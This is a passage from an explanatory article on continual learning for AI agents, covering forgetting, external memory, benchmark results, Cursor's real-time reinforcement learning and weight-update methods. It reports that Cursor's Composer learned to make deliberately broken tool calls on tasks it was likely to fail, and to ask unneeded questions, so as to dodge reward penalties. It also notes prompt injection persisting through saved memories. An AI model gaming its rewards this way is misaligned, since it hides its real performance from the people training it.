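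This makes forgetting look more like an engineering problem, at least over one or two rounds of training. Months of daily updates are a much harder test. If each update erased 0.5% of a model's remaining older abilities, the model would have about 52% of the abilities it started with after 130 working days (0.995<sup>130</sup>). Real losses may not compound like this, and replay could reverse some of them, but a loss too small to notice in one round could still ruin a model that learns every day. Careful tuning also requires someone to decide which old abilities to check.

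Some abilities that a network seems to have forgotten may be recoverable. Several studies cited in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* found that a network's earlier layers often keep information about old tasks while its output layers change, so retraining only the output layers restores much of the lost performance. Kotha and colleagues, cited in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, concluded that fine-tuning mainly distorts how a language model infers which task it has been given, rather than erasing its abilities.

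### Learning that builds on itself

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* concludes that scale and pretraining have greatly reduced forgetting and loss of plasticity, but not eliminated them. It identifies cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next easier, as the weakest point now. Language models often fail to learn an entirely new field quickly and reliably, even though they have already trained on an enormous number of tasks.

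This is the article's judgement, and it gives no measurement comparing the two difficulties. But the methods in this area suggest why cumulative learning is a separate problem. Replay and consolidation protect old performance, and continual backpropagation preserves the ability to learn. Some transfer can follow, as when Dohare's network quickly learned its 5,000th pair of categories, but those tasks were all of one kind. Dohare and colleagues describe keeping plasticity as only the first step towards fast learning on future data.

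Cumulative learning is difficult because a system would need some way to favour solutions that will help with tasks it has not yet seen. In the two-weight model, the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) both solve task A perfectly, so training on A alone gives no reason to prefer either, even though only one of them also solves task B without further training.

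## Memory kept outside the weights

A model whose weights never change can't forget what it learned in training. Companies that sell AI agents take advantage of this by keeping the weights fixed and storing the agent's experience as text, in files, databases and the conversation itself. This avoids both catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity. But the software has to save the right things and find them again later, and a model with fixed weights has to make good use of material it has only just read.

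*CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an agent that kept a written memory between attempts at tasks, such as growing a plant, in a simulated world. The agent's weights stayed fixed, but on repeated trials it scored 23 percentage points higher than an earlier agent that also learned by reflecting on its attempts. Memories from old tasks raised its scores on first attempts at new ones by 13 points.

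### How a system with fixed weights remembers

The simplest place to keep experience is the context window, and the newest models can find things reliably even in very long inputs. In OpenAI's "eight-needle" test, a model must find a particular item among several similar ones hidden in a long text. Simon Willison, a software developer, notes on his weblog that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% with inputs of up to a million.

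For larger collections, developers use retrieval. Software cuts the stored documents into passages and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It converts the current request in the same way and ranks the passages by

similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

where *q* is the vector for the request and *d* is the vector for a passage. The software copies the highest-ranked passages, perhaps ten of them, into the context window. The model never sees the rest.

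Commercial products combine several such methods. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, memory features are now standard in Claude and ChatGPT. These features summarise past conversations into a user profile, which the software inserts at the start of each new conversation. Coding agents load an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in every session. They can also use skills, each of which is a folder of instructions and resources for one kind of task. The agent opens a skill only when that task comes up, so a large collection takes up little of the context window.

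A long conversation eventually fills the context window. Compaction replaces the conversation with a summary, and the agent continues from there. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent, keep the model's private reasoning in the conversation history and summarise the history when it grows too long. Researchers have also trained agents to manage their own context. In a method called Context-Folding, an agent splits off a subtask and afterwards keeps only a short summary of it. This shrinks the active context to about a tenth of its size.

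Documents can also be compressed into something other than words. In 2025, Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues proposed Cartridges, which make use of the internal record that a Transformer keeps as it reads. For every token, each attention layer stores a key, which later tokens use to judge whether the earlier one is relevant, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. This record normally grows with the text. A Cartridge is a smaller set of keys and values with a fixed size, and developers train it before use:

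1. The model generates practice conversations about the documents.
2. A training program compares two predictions of each next token, one made with the documents in the context window and one made with the Cartridge in their place.
3. The program adjusts the numbers in the Cartridge until the predictions match closely. It doesn't change the model's weights.

In symbols, training looks for the Cartridge *Z* that minimises the average of

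*D*( *p*(· | documents, *x*) ‖ *p*(· | *Z*, *x*) )

where *x* is the practice conversation so far and *D* measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. Developers can use the same comparison to train a context into the weights themselves. A Cartridge takes time and computation to make, and someone has to update it when the documents change, whereas a written note is ready to use at once.

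### Two days in the invoice office

Suppose the invoice agent has an instruction file, a searchable store of notes and automatic compaction. It works all day Monday in one long session and starts a new one on Tuesday.

| What happens on Monday | What the software keeps | What the agent has on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor explains that one supplier bills freight separately | A line in the instruction file | The rule, from the first invoice |
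| The agent finds that another supplier prints the order number in a box marked "your ref." | A note in the searchable store | The note, if the search connects it with the right invoice |
| A supplier disputes a payment of £1,418.60 | A few words in a summary: "payment dispute open" | The fact of the dispute, without the amount |
| After forty corrections, the agent codes unclear items the way the office prefers | Nothing, because nobody has put the preference into words | Nothing |

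Most of these losses can be repaired. A better search might find the second note, and a more careful summary would include the amount. But the agent may not notice that anything is missing. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) uses the term "agent aging" for a gradual loss of reliability as an agent's memory and history change. Such an agent can still answer fluently after losing an exact value that matters.

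The last row is harder to fix. By Monday afternoon the forty corrections are in the context window, and the agent's coding has improved because of them. The agent could try to write down what it has learned, but an office's preferences about unclear items may not fit into a short rule. Saving all forty cases would preserve more but take up more space.

### How much there is to remember

An agent that works 8 hours a day for 250 days, and reads or writes 10,000 tokens an hour, handles

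250 × 8 × 10,000 = 20,000,000 tokens a year.

That is twenty times what a one-million-token window can hold. At this rate, the window fills after twelve and a half working days. The hourly figure is an assumption, equal to about 7,500 English words. An agent that reasons at length about every invoice could use many times more.

Enlarging the window twentyfold would require far more computation, because the number of pairs of tokens that a standard Transformer compares grows with the square of the length. Reading 20 million tokens at once would involve 400 times as many comparisons as reading one million. Summaries require much less computation. If the software reduced each day's 80,000 tokens to 1,000, a year would fit into a quarter of the window. But the software would have to discard 79 of every 80 tokens before anyone knew which ones would matter in month six.

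The employee doesn't remember every invoice either. Her knowledge of the suppliers might fit on a few pages, if someone could write it down. So the size of the record doesn't rule out stored text, but it does mean the agent has to choose well what to keep. Ordinary benchmarks don't test this choice because they start every task afresh.

### Measuring what an agent learns

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system twice on the same problems. In one run the system kept its history from problem to problem, and in the other it started every problem with no history. They call the difference the gain, and they normalise it as

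*g* = (*r*<sub>with</sub> − *r*<sub>without</sub>) / (*r*<sub>max</sub> − *r*<sub>without</sub>)

where the first two terms are the average scores with and without history, and *r*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible score. A gain of zero means that experience did not help, and a negative gain means that it made the system worse. Without this correction, a strong model that learned nothing could appear to be a better learner than a weaker one that improved.

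The benchmark has six tasks, with 301 problems in all:

- **Database queries.** The agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names. It has 15 exploratory queries for each question, and its score is the share it leaves unused. Halfway through, the tables change.
- **Radio monitoring.** The agent lists the transmitters in a band over 90 scans, including those that are temporarily silent.
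- **Sales forecasting.** In each of 12 years it sees one shop's recent sales and predicts demand at three shops.
- **Poker.** It plays 120 hands against opponents that follow fixed strategies with weaknesses, and some of the opponents return later.
- **Medical studies.** It estimates survival for groups of patients in 20 studies, each of which measures only some of the relevant variables.
- **Programming.** It carries out 19 jobs in a codebase whose layout it has to learn.

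On the database task, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 with history and 0.205 without. Its gain was therefore (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205), or about 44%. Averaged over all six tasks, gains were much lower:

| Memory system | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
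| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad that the model rewrites | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model rewrites | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

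Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did beat the notepads and ACE, but with GPT-5.4 its gain was almost the same as Mem0's. The margins of error are also wide, about nine points either way for the full history with GPT-5.4. The tasks also favour keeping the full history, because tens of problems fill less of a context window than a year of work would. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) accepts this criticism and plans longer tasks.

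A gain of 25% sounds low partly because it is measured against a ceiling no learner could reach. On the database task, a perfect score requires answering every question without any exploratory queries, including the first question about a database the agent has never seen. In poker, the ceiling comes from an expert who knows every opponent's strategy from the start. The distance to 100% therefore overstates what the systems failed to learn.

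The benefit of memory varied by task. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of any system in sales forecasting, where it scored 10.1 out of 12, compared with 4.3 without memory. But at poker, the same system won about 317 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) without memory and only 115 with its notes. The best system overall, Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, learned most clearly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, where an agent does well largely by keeping a record of past sales or known transmitters. It gained little at poker or in the medical studies, where it had to draw a general conclusion from scattered evidence. Programming fits this pattern less well, since an agent could also record the layout of a codebase.

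### How stored experience goes wrong

Some of the failures in *Continual Learning Bench* came from forgetting. In the sales task, one agent decided that its sales forecast for a king-size bed frame in New York was too high, and cut it to a flat 230 or so a year. A year later it decided that this was too low, and predicted growth from 321 to 580. It did not use the earlier feedback to settle on a figure in between.

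Others came from agents failing to use what they had stored. In the fifteenth medical study, an agent with a notepad had to estimate survival for 28 groups of patients, defined by variables that earlier studies had measured but this one had not. The agent decided that the groups belonged to "a different study schema", gave the same estimate for all 28, and scored almost nothing. No system learned to combine the studies, though experts had judged the task learnable. In the database task, agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

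These failures resemble the conflict between keeping old abilities and acquiring new ones in networks whose weights change. The 2026 survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that external stores move this conflict rather than remove it. An agent that saves everything learns quickly but clutters its store, and one that saves very little avoids the clutter but misses information.

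*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) studied the trade-off by controlling how much tasks had in common. In some sequences, later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, while in others nothing guaranteed that earlier work would be useful. Memory designs differed clearly in how well they picked up new material when the sequence had reusable parts. In the other sequences, and on separate held-out tasks, gains were often small and stored experience sometimes made agents worse. An agent in a real office gets both kinds of work and has to tell them apart. *ContinualSkillBench* orders 100 connected subtasks in each of five fields by difficulty. Working through them in sequence usually helped, but the size of the gain varied widely with the model and the field.

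In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents short series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. As in *Continual Learning Bench*, they compared agents that kept their session and files with agents that started afresh. After a quarter of the time, agents with a history led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale, but by the deadline their lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 had substantially better final results with its history, by 7.6 points, and the stronger Opus 5 did slightly worse with its history than without it.

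Most of the early lead came from reaching a first working solution sooner or from that solution being better. Once Qin and colleagues allowed for both, none of the agents with a history improved faster than its counterpart. But each series had only three to five problems, and the researchers ran most comparisons only once.

They also tested whether the content of the notes mattered. In one series of forecasting problems, every session started fresh, but some agents received cards relevant to the series. On these cards, an agent had recorded its earlier findings, the evidence for them and the conditions in which they might fail. Other agents received cards from an unrelated series. Relevant cards gave three of the four models tested a better first solution than irrelevant ones did, but made their later search less efficient. The fourth model, Sonnet 4.6, had a worse first solution with relevant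 cards but then searched more efficiently. Relevant cards did not reliably improve any model's final results, and very specific cards sometimes kept Sonnet 4.6 using a weaker kind of forecasting model. This is the strongest evidence here that an agent can have the right note without being able to use it, though it comes from a single series of problems.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The best result for external memory comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages its memory. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses context management from the model's provider. The second run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the first.

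The weights were the same both times. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The second harness also preserved Astra's internal reasoning between requests and compacted the conversation when it grew long. OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which struggled to learn over time when the harness discarded its reasoning and dropped the oldest part of the conversation.

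An agent can lose much of its ability to learn within a task because of the surrounding software. Some failures that look like an inability to learn may have the same cause, and ordinary engineering can fix those. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes the stronger claim that Opus 5's score rose from 30.16% to 99.95% once the company's harness gave it a few basic tools, including file operations. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but the company has published the code, so others can check it.

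Both harnesses let Astra keep some information, so its two scores aren't a comparison of memory with no memory. They also don't separate the effect of preserved reasoning from that of compaction. The larger limitation is that notes in the standard harness last for only one environment. The benchmark tests how well an agent learns the rules of a new game while playing it, as the employee might learn a new accounting program in an afternoon. It doesn't test whether lessons from one game help in another, or whether they are still usable after months of other work.

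Even so, the result weakens one argument against frozen models, since a model with fixed weights can evidently do more with new experience than look up similar cases. ARC Prize reports that Astra described unfamiliar environments as compact sets of logical rules, in a shorthand it developed itself, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The systems in *Continual Learning Bench* used models from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and nobody has published results for Astra on those tasks.

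### Whether notes can replace learned skill

*Prosaic Continual Learning* bases its case for external memory on long context windows, good summaries and detailed documentation, all of which exist and are improving. The post predicts that the combination will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027. It expects someone to eventually develop a way to make lasting changes to the weights, but argues that most of the benefits can arrive without a theoretical breakthrough.

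In the comments, a reader objected that notes are a poor substitute for expertise, because people who rely on notes have to keep looking things up and the notes take up attention they need for the task. An expert has absorbed the material and no longer has to think about it. The author replied that people may need to absorb knowledge only because they can hold so few things in mind at once. A model can have hundreds of pages in its context and read them almost instantly, so its notes may work more like a person's memories than a notebook. The reader answered that models also have trouble attending to everything in a long context, and that much depends on how this improves with scale.

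A company can also read and correct notes, and storing private information in them keeps it out of the model. When a stronger model becomes available, the company can give it the notes, whereas skills trained into the old model's weights would not transfer so easily. But text that the agent saves automatically can be dangerous. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) warns about prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material the model will read. If the agent saves the instruction as a memory, an attack that would have ended with the session can continue for months.

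That paper's main argument is that retrieval adds to what an agent can consult without changing what it can do unaided. It also presents a theorem that a system relying on retrieval needs more examples than a suitable learner that changes its weights. The theorem assumes that the frozen model keeps making more than some minimum number of errors on new cases, even with its notes available.

The difference comes from combinations. Suppose an office has 20 suppliers and 10 types of charge, and the right treatment depends on both. An agent that can only follow a note about the exact case needs 200 notes, one for each combination. A learner that works out separately how each supplier and each type of charge behaves might need only about 30 examples. But a frozen model that could combine a note about the supplier with a note about the charge would also need about 30 notes, and the theorem's condition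 would not hold. So the theorem doesn't show whether notes are enough. That depends on how well models combine what they read, and the evidence is mixed. The agents in the medical studies failed to combine evidence from different sources, while Astra worked out general rules from its own experience.

Combining notes may become harder as knowledge builds up in layers, a point Byrnes also makes in arguing that a frozen imitator cannot keep learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly argues that in-context learning probably recombines ideas the model already has, while weight changes could form new ones. The invoice job needs few ideas that are new to a language model, so good notes might be enough there. A research field with its own concepts, each defined in terms of earlier ones, would be a harder test, and the published benchmarks contain nothing like it. Asawa himself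 favours changing the weights. He suspects that researchers keep adding memory to models not designed to learn continually because they have already invested so much in training them.

An intermediate option is to train models to take better notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* sketches an untested way to do this. A model does one task and writes notes, then attempts a second task with those notes, and the reward depends on its success at both. This would use the same kind of reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models, but across two sessions instead of one. It should teach a model to record the amount of a disputed payment, because leaving it out would soon cause a failure. It would be much less effective for a detail that matters only six months later, because training would have to simulate all the work in between before it could reward the note.

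## Feeding deployment experience back into the weights

A developer can periodically train a model on an agent's saved experience and redeploy the updated model, instead of keeping that experience as notes. The weights stay fixed between updates, but updates can be frequent. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, can replace its coding model's weights several times a day.

### Cursor's training on live use

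Cursor first tried this with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

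0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so training favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a similar system for Composer, Cursor's agent for longer programming tasks, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Each cycle takes about five hours:

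1. The editor records how users respond to the current model, over billions of tokens.
2. Cursor converts these responses into rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor tests the new version for signs that it has become worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and starts again.

Speed matters because this kind of reinforcement learning works best on the current model's own attempts. Even then the signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data.

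Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. Edits by the improved version were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and Cursor didn't publish margins of error or say how many updates produced them. But they show that a company can keep changing the weights of a commercial model without ruining it.

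The system also taught Composer some bad habits. Cursor at first discarded any attempt in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards. Composer's weights change in response to its work, but people still have to supervise what it learns.

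### One model for all users

Composer's updates go into one model that its users share. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is only exploring versions for particular organisations. The system therefore learns what programmers in general want, unlike an employee, who learns one job.

Suppose a thousand offices use an invoice agent trained this way. In 999 of them, a mismatch with the purchase order is an error, and in the remaining one it usually means that a supplier bills freight separately. If the agent's input doesn't show which office it is working for, training will teach it to flag the mismatch everywhere. If the input includes the office's notes, training can teach the agent to check them for exceptions and follow any it finds. Shared training can make an agent better at using local knowledge, while the knowledge stays in the notes.

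To put the freight rule into the weights, the office would need its own version of the model, or at least its own added weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* lists the expense and technical difficulty of updating models often, or differently for each user, as practical obstacles. A single office also produces far less data than Cursor, which uses billions of tokens in each cycle. At the 80,000 tokens a day assumed earlier for the invoice agent, producing one billion would take 12,500 working days, or 50 years. To learn one office's job through its weights, an agent would need a method that gets much more from each example.

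### Why a model's own outputs matter

Such a method must also avoid damaging the model's other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate supplied answers. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. They tried many training settings for each method, then compared models that had learned the new task equally well. Those trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while ordinary fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting.

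Their explanation is that a task often has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If training rewards either correct answer and keeps their relative frequencies, the model will end up choosing A 80% of the time and B 20%. If a teacher supplies only B, the model will end up choosing B every time. We can measure each change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

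*D*(*Q* ‖ *P*) = Σ<sub>y</sub> *Q*(*y*) log(*Q*(*y*) / *P*(*y*))

where *P* gives the probability of each answer *y* before training and *Q* gives it afterwards. The divergence is log 2, or 0.69, for the first change and log 10, or 2.30, for the second. Both models answer every question correctly, but the second has moved much further from its starting point.

The researchers tested the explanation on a small network that had learned to classify images of digits and clothing. They then trained it to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. The divergence on this new task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. (That figure is for the divergence with *P* and *Q* swapped; the version above accounted for 93%.) Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for at most 58%, even when they weighted changes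 by importance, as elastic weight consolidation does. The link was weaker in the language models, where the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

In another comparison, reinforcement learning did about as well when it ignored the wrong attempts, so its advantage came from training on the model's own outputs. But in the digit experiment, ordinary fine-tuning could do even better if its labels changed the model as little as possible. This fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that careful ordinary fine-tuning can avoid much of the usual damage. The researchers can't yet explain why a larger change in behaviour on a new task disrupts old abilities, and they did not test the largest models.

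### Teaching a model from its own context

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and in many jobs nobody provides one. A supervisor is more likely to correct the work or show how to do it. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use such demonstrations to train a model on its own outputs. The method has one model play two roles:

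1. The student receives a task *x* and writes an answer.
2. The teacher is the same model with an expert's demonstration *c* added to its context. It gives its own probabilities for each token of the student's answer.
3. A training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

In the invoice office, the student would see only the invoice, while the teacher would also see how the supervisor had handled it. After training, the agent should be able to handle that kind of invoice without seeing a demonstration.

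In theory, the method minimises

*D*( π<sub>θ</sub>(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*, *c*) )

where the first distribution is the student's and the second is the teacher's. Suppose the student gives "error" a probability of 0.9 and "separate freight" 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is then 0.9 · log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15, and it falls to zero as the student comes to match the teacher. In practice, the researchers got better results with the two distributions swapped. They also based the teacher on a running average of the student's recent weights, because training became unstable when it used the latest weights.

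The method depends on in-context learning, since the teacher has to be able to use the demonstration. In a test of tool use, a model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of the tasks unaided and all of them with a suitable demonstration. The researchers then trained this model on each of three skills separately. In the table, the score for older abilities is the average of six general tests, on which the model scored 65.5% before training.

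| New skill | Score before training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After self-distillation | Older abilities, ordinary fine-tuning | Older abilities, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medical reasoning | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

The table probably overstates self-distillation's advantage in retention. Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the new skill, and Joshi and colleagues showed that this can select unnecessarily damaging settings for ordinary fine-tuning. But self-distillation also learned the new skills better, and the choice of settings does not explain that as easily.

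Self-distillation also worked for new facts. After training on material about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, it scored 98%, compared with 80%. A model that could read the right article scored 91% on direct questions and 100% on indirect ones, so self-distillation moved nearly all of the usable knowledge into the weights.

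The benefit of self-distillation grew with model size. On science questions, the model with 3 billion weights was too weak a teacher, and self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It did 4 points better with 7 billion weights and 7 points better with 14 billion. This trend is encouraging for larger models, but self-distillation took about four times as long to run as ordinary fine-tuning. It also worked poorly for large changes in behaviour, such as teaching a model to reason at length when it didn't already do so.

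### Updating a few memory slots

Another way to limit forgetting is to choose which weights can change. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots learned during pretraining. For each token, the model looks up a few slots and combines their contents. These slots are part of the model's weights, unlike the notes in an external store.

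Even updating only the slots in use causes forgetting, because some of them serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore gave each slot *i* a score:

*s*<sub>i</sub> = *f*<sub>i</sub> · log( (*N* + 1) / (*n*<sub>i</sub> + 1) )

Here *f*<sub>i</sub> is the slot's share of all lookups for the new material, *N* is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text (1,000 in the paper), and *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot used in all 1,000 batches scores zero, however often the new material uses it. For a slot used in only nine, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training changes only the highest-scoring slots.

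The researchers taught models with about 1.3 billion weights a sequence of 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time. They updated 500 slots at each step, or about half a million of the table's billion numbers. Then they measured how far the models' scores had fallen on a separate set of factual questions:

| Training method | Fall in score on other questions |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight | 89% |
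| Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

With sparse memory fine-tuning, the model learned at least as many of the new facts as it did with the other methods. A gentler training procedure reduced forgetting with the other methods, but the model also learned less.

In a second test, the models learned from 1,824 short passages of Wikipedia articles, again one at a time. Sparse memory fine-tuning matched the other methods on questions about the articles and caused much less forgetting. This is the longest sequence of separate lessons in the experiments described here, but both tests covered only facts. The researchers had to restate each fact or passage in many ways to fill a training batch, and they acknowledge that a searchable store would be the natural solution for facts. They hope to extend the method to skills such as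 programming, where looking up a similar case may not help. The method also requires a model with a memory layer, though *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports rapid learning with little forgetting after adding such layers to already pretrained models.

### A model that writes its own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and lists its implications. A training program fine-tunes the model on this list, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the text. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write the kinds of lists that lead to better answers.

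A model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training and 33.5% after training on the passages alone. Adding implications that the model had written itself to the training material raised this to 39.7%, and training the model to write better ones raised it to 47.0%. Implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. The form of the training material evidently matters a great deal, and a model can learn to prepare it better.

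SEAL did less well at retaining what it learned. When the researchers trained it on one passage after another, its performance on earlier passages gradually declined. SEAL had no special protection against forgetting, so other methods might reduce the loss. It is also slow, because testing a single list takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of reinforcement learning used 50 passages with five lists for each, which would take two to three hours if run one after another.

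People also made most of the decisions about what the model should learn. They supplied the passages and questions and fixed the procedure for changing the weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model could in principle write any program for changing itself, but SEAL and the paper's own follow-up let the model choose only training data and a few settings.

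### Deciding what to learn from experience

In SEAL's experiments, ready-made questions defined what was worth learning, but office work doesn't come with such questions. The invoice agent's record of a day may contain a useful exception, a typing mistake, a supervisor's passing irritation and hundreds of routine invoices. If the agent trains on all of it, it may learn the mistake along with the exception.

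Cursor gets unusually good feedback because most users respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge a complete result. In the invoice office, a duplicate payment may go unnoticed until the end of the quarter, and someone then has to trace it to a decision made weeks earlier.

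Agents also get only one attempt at most real work. Reasoning models are usually trained by comparing several attempts at the same problem, but an agent can't pay the same supplier four different ways to see which works best. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this situation that saves each attempt and uses it in several updates. On one adversarial task, updating the weights helped more with later tasks and caused less forgetting than keeping experience in the context window. The system had to reuse past attempts to learn from so few.

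It can be hard to tell which step caused a result, even when the feedback on that result is clear. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in which one bad tool call hardly affects the final reward. Cursor's solution resembles self-distillation. It adds a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, to the model's context at the point of the mistake, then trains the model to behave without the hint as it does with it. Cursor used this method on a model with about a trillion weights, so the basic technique is practical at commercial scale. But Cursor applied it before the model's release, and something still had to identify the mistake and supply the right hint.

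Self-distillation depends on similar help. In the experiment with facts about natural disasters, the model answered 89% of direct questions correctly when its teacher saw both the article and a worked answer, but only 75% when the teacher saw the article alone. An office has far more documents than worked answers. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from poor demonstrations or ordinary conversations to future work.

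A developer also has to decide whose feedback to trust. Transformer warns that if a model learned from every user's feedback, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones could eventually make it forget its original training. Simple training on feedback doesn't filter out bad advice the way an employee can when it comes from a colleague.

### Keeping old abilities over many updates

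Most of these experiments were short compared with the roughly 130 updates an agent would go through in six months if it trained every working day.

| Method | Number of weights | Longest sequence of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's real-time training | Not published for Composer 1.5 | Unknown, with updates as often as every five hours |
| Self-distillation | 7 billion (up to 14 billion on a single task) | Three skills |
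| Sparse memory fine-tuning | About 1.3 billion | 1,824 short passages |
| SEAL | 7 billion | A series of passages, with gradual forgetting |
| *RL's Razor* | 3 billion for language, 7 billion for robotics | One new task at a time |

In the test with three skills, self-distillation preserved each skill as the model learned the next, while ordinary fine-tuning quickly damaged the earlier ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) separately tests eight methods on a model with 8 billion weights. The model trained on tool use, financial questions and biology in turn, with 500 examples of each. Only an adapted version of self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. One method that left the weights alone and rewrote the model's instructions gained almost 40% on the financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology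 stage. So keeping the weights fixed does not protect a skill if later experience can overwrite the instructions it depends on.

The same experiments exposed a weakness of methods that keep a model close to its earlier behaviour. When facts changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, methods based on self-distillation struggled to replace outdated answers. Reinforcement learning adapted best, but it was sensitive to noisy rewards, and in this test its rewards came from known correct answers. If the freight supplier changes its billing in July, the invoice agent must forget the old rule while remembering everything else. Minimising change isn't enough for this, because the method also needs a way to identify outdated knowledge.

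Cursor has the most experience with repeated updates to a commercial model, but its version of the problem is easier. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says the company wants all of the model's capacity to serve software engineering inside its own editor. Cursor can therefore accept losses in other abilities that would matter in a general assistant.

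## Models that change their own weights while they run

Cursor takes hours to turn its users' reactions into new weights, using a separate training run. In test-time training, by contrast, a model changes some of its own weights while it processes its input. An invoice agent built this way would end the day with slightly different weights than it started with, without a developer having to start a training run.

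### A memory that learns as text arrives

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), a Google Research paper, added a small memory network to a Transformer. Attention covers only a limited stretch of text, and the memory network is meant to retain what came before that stretch.

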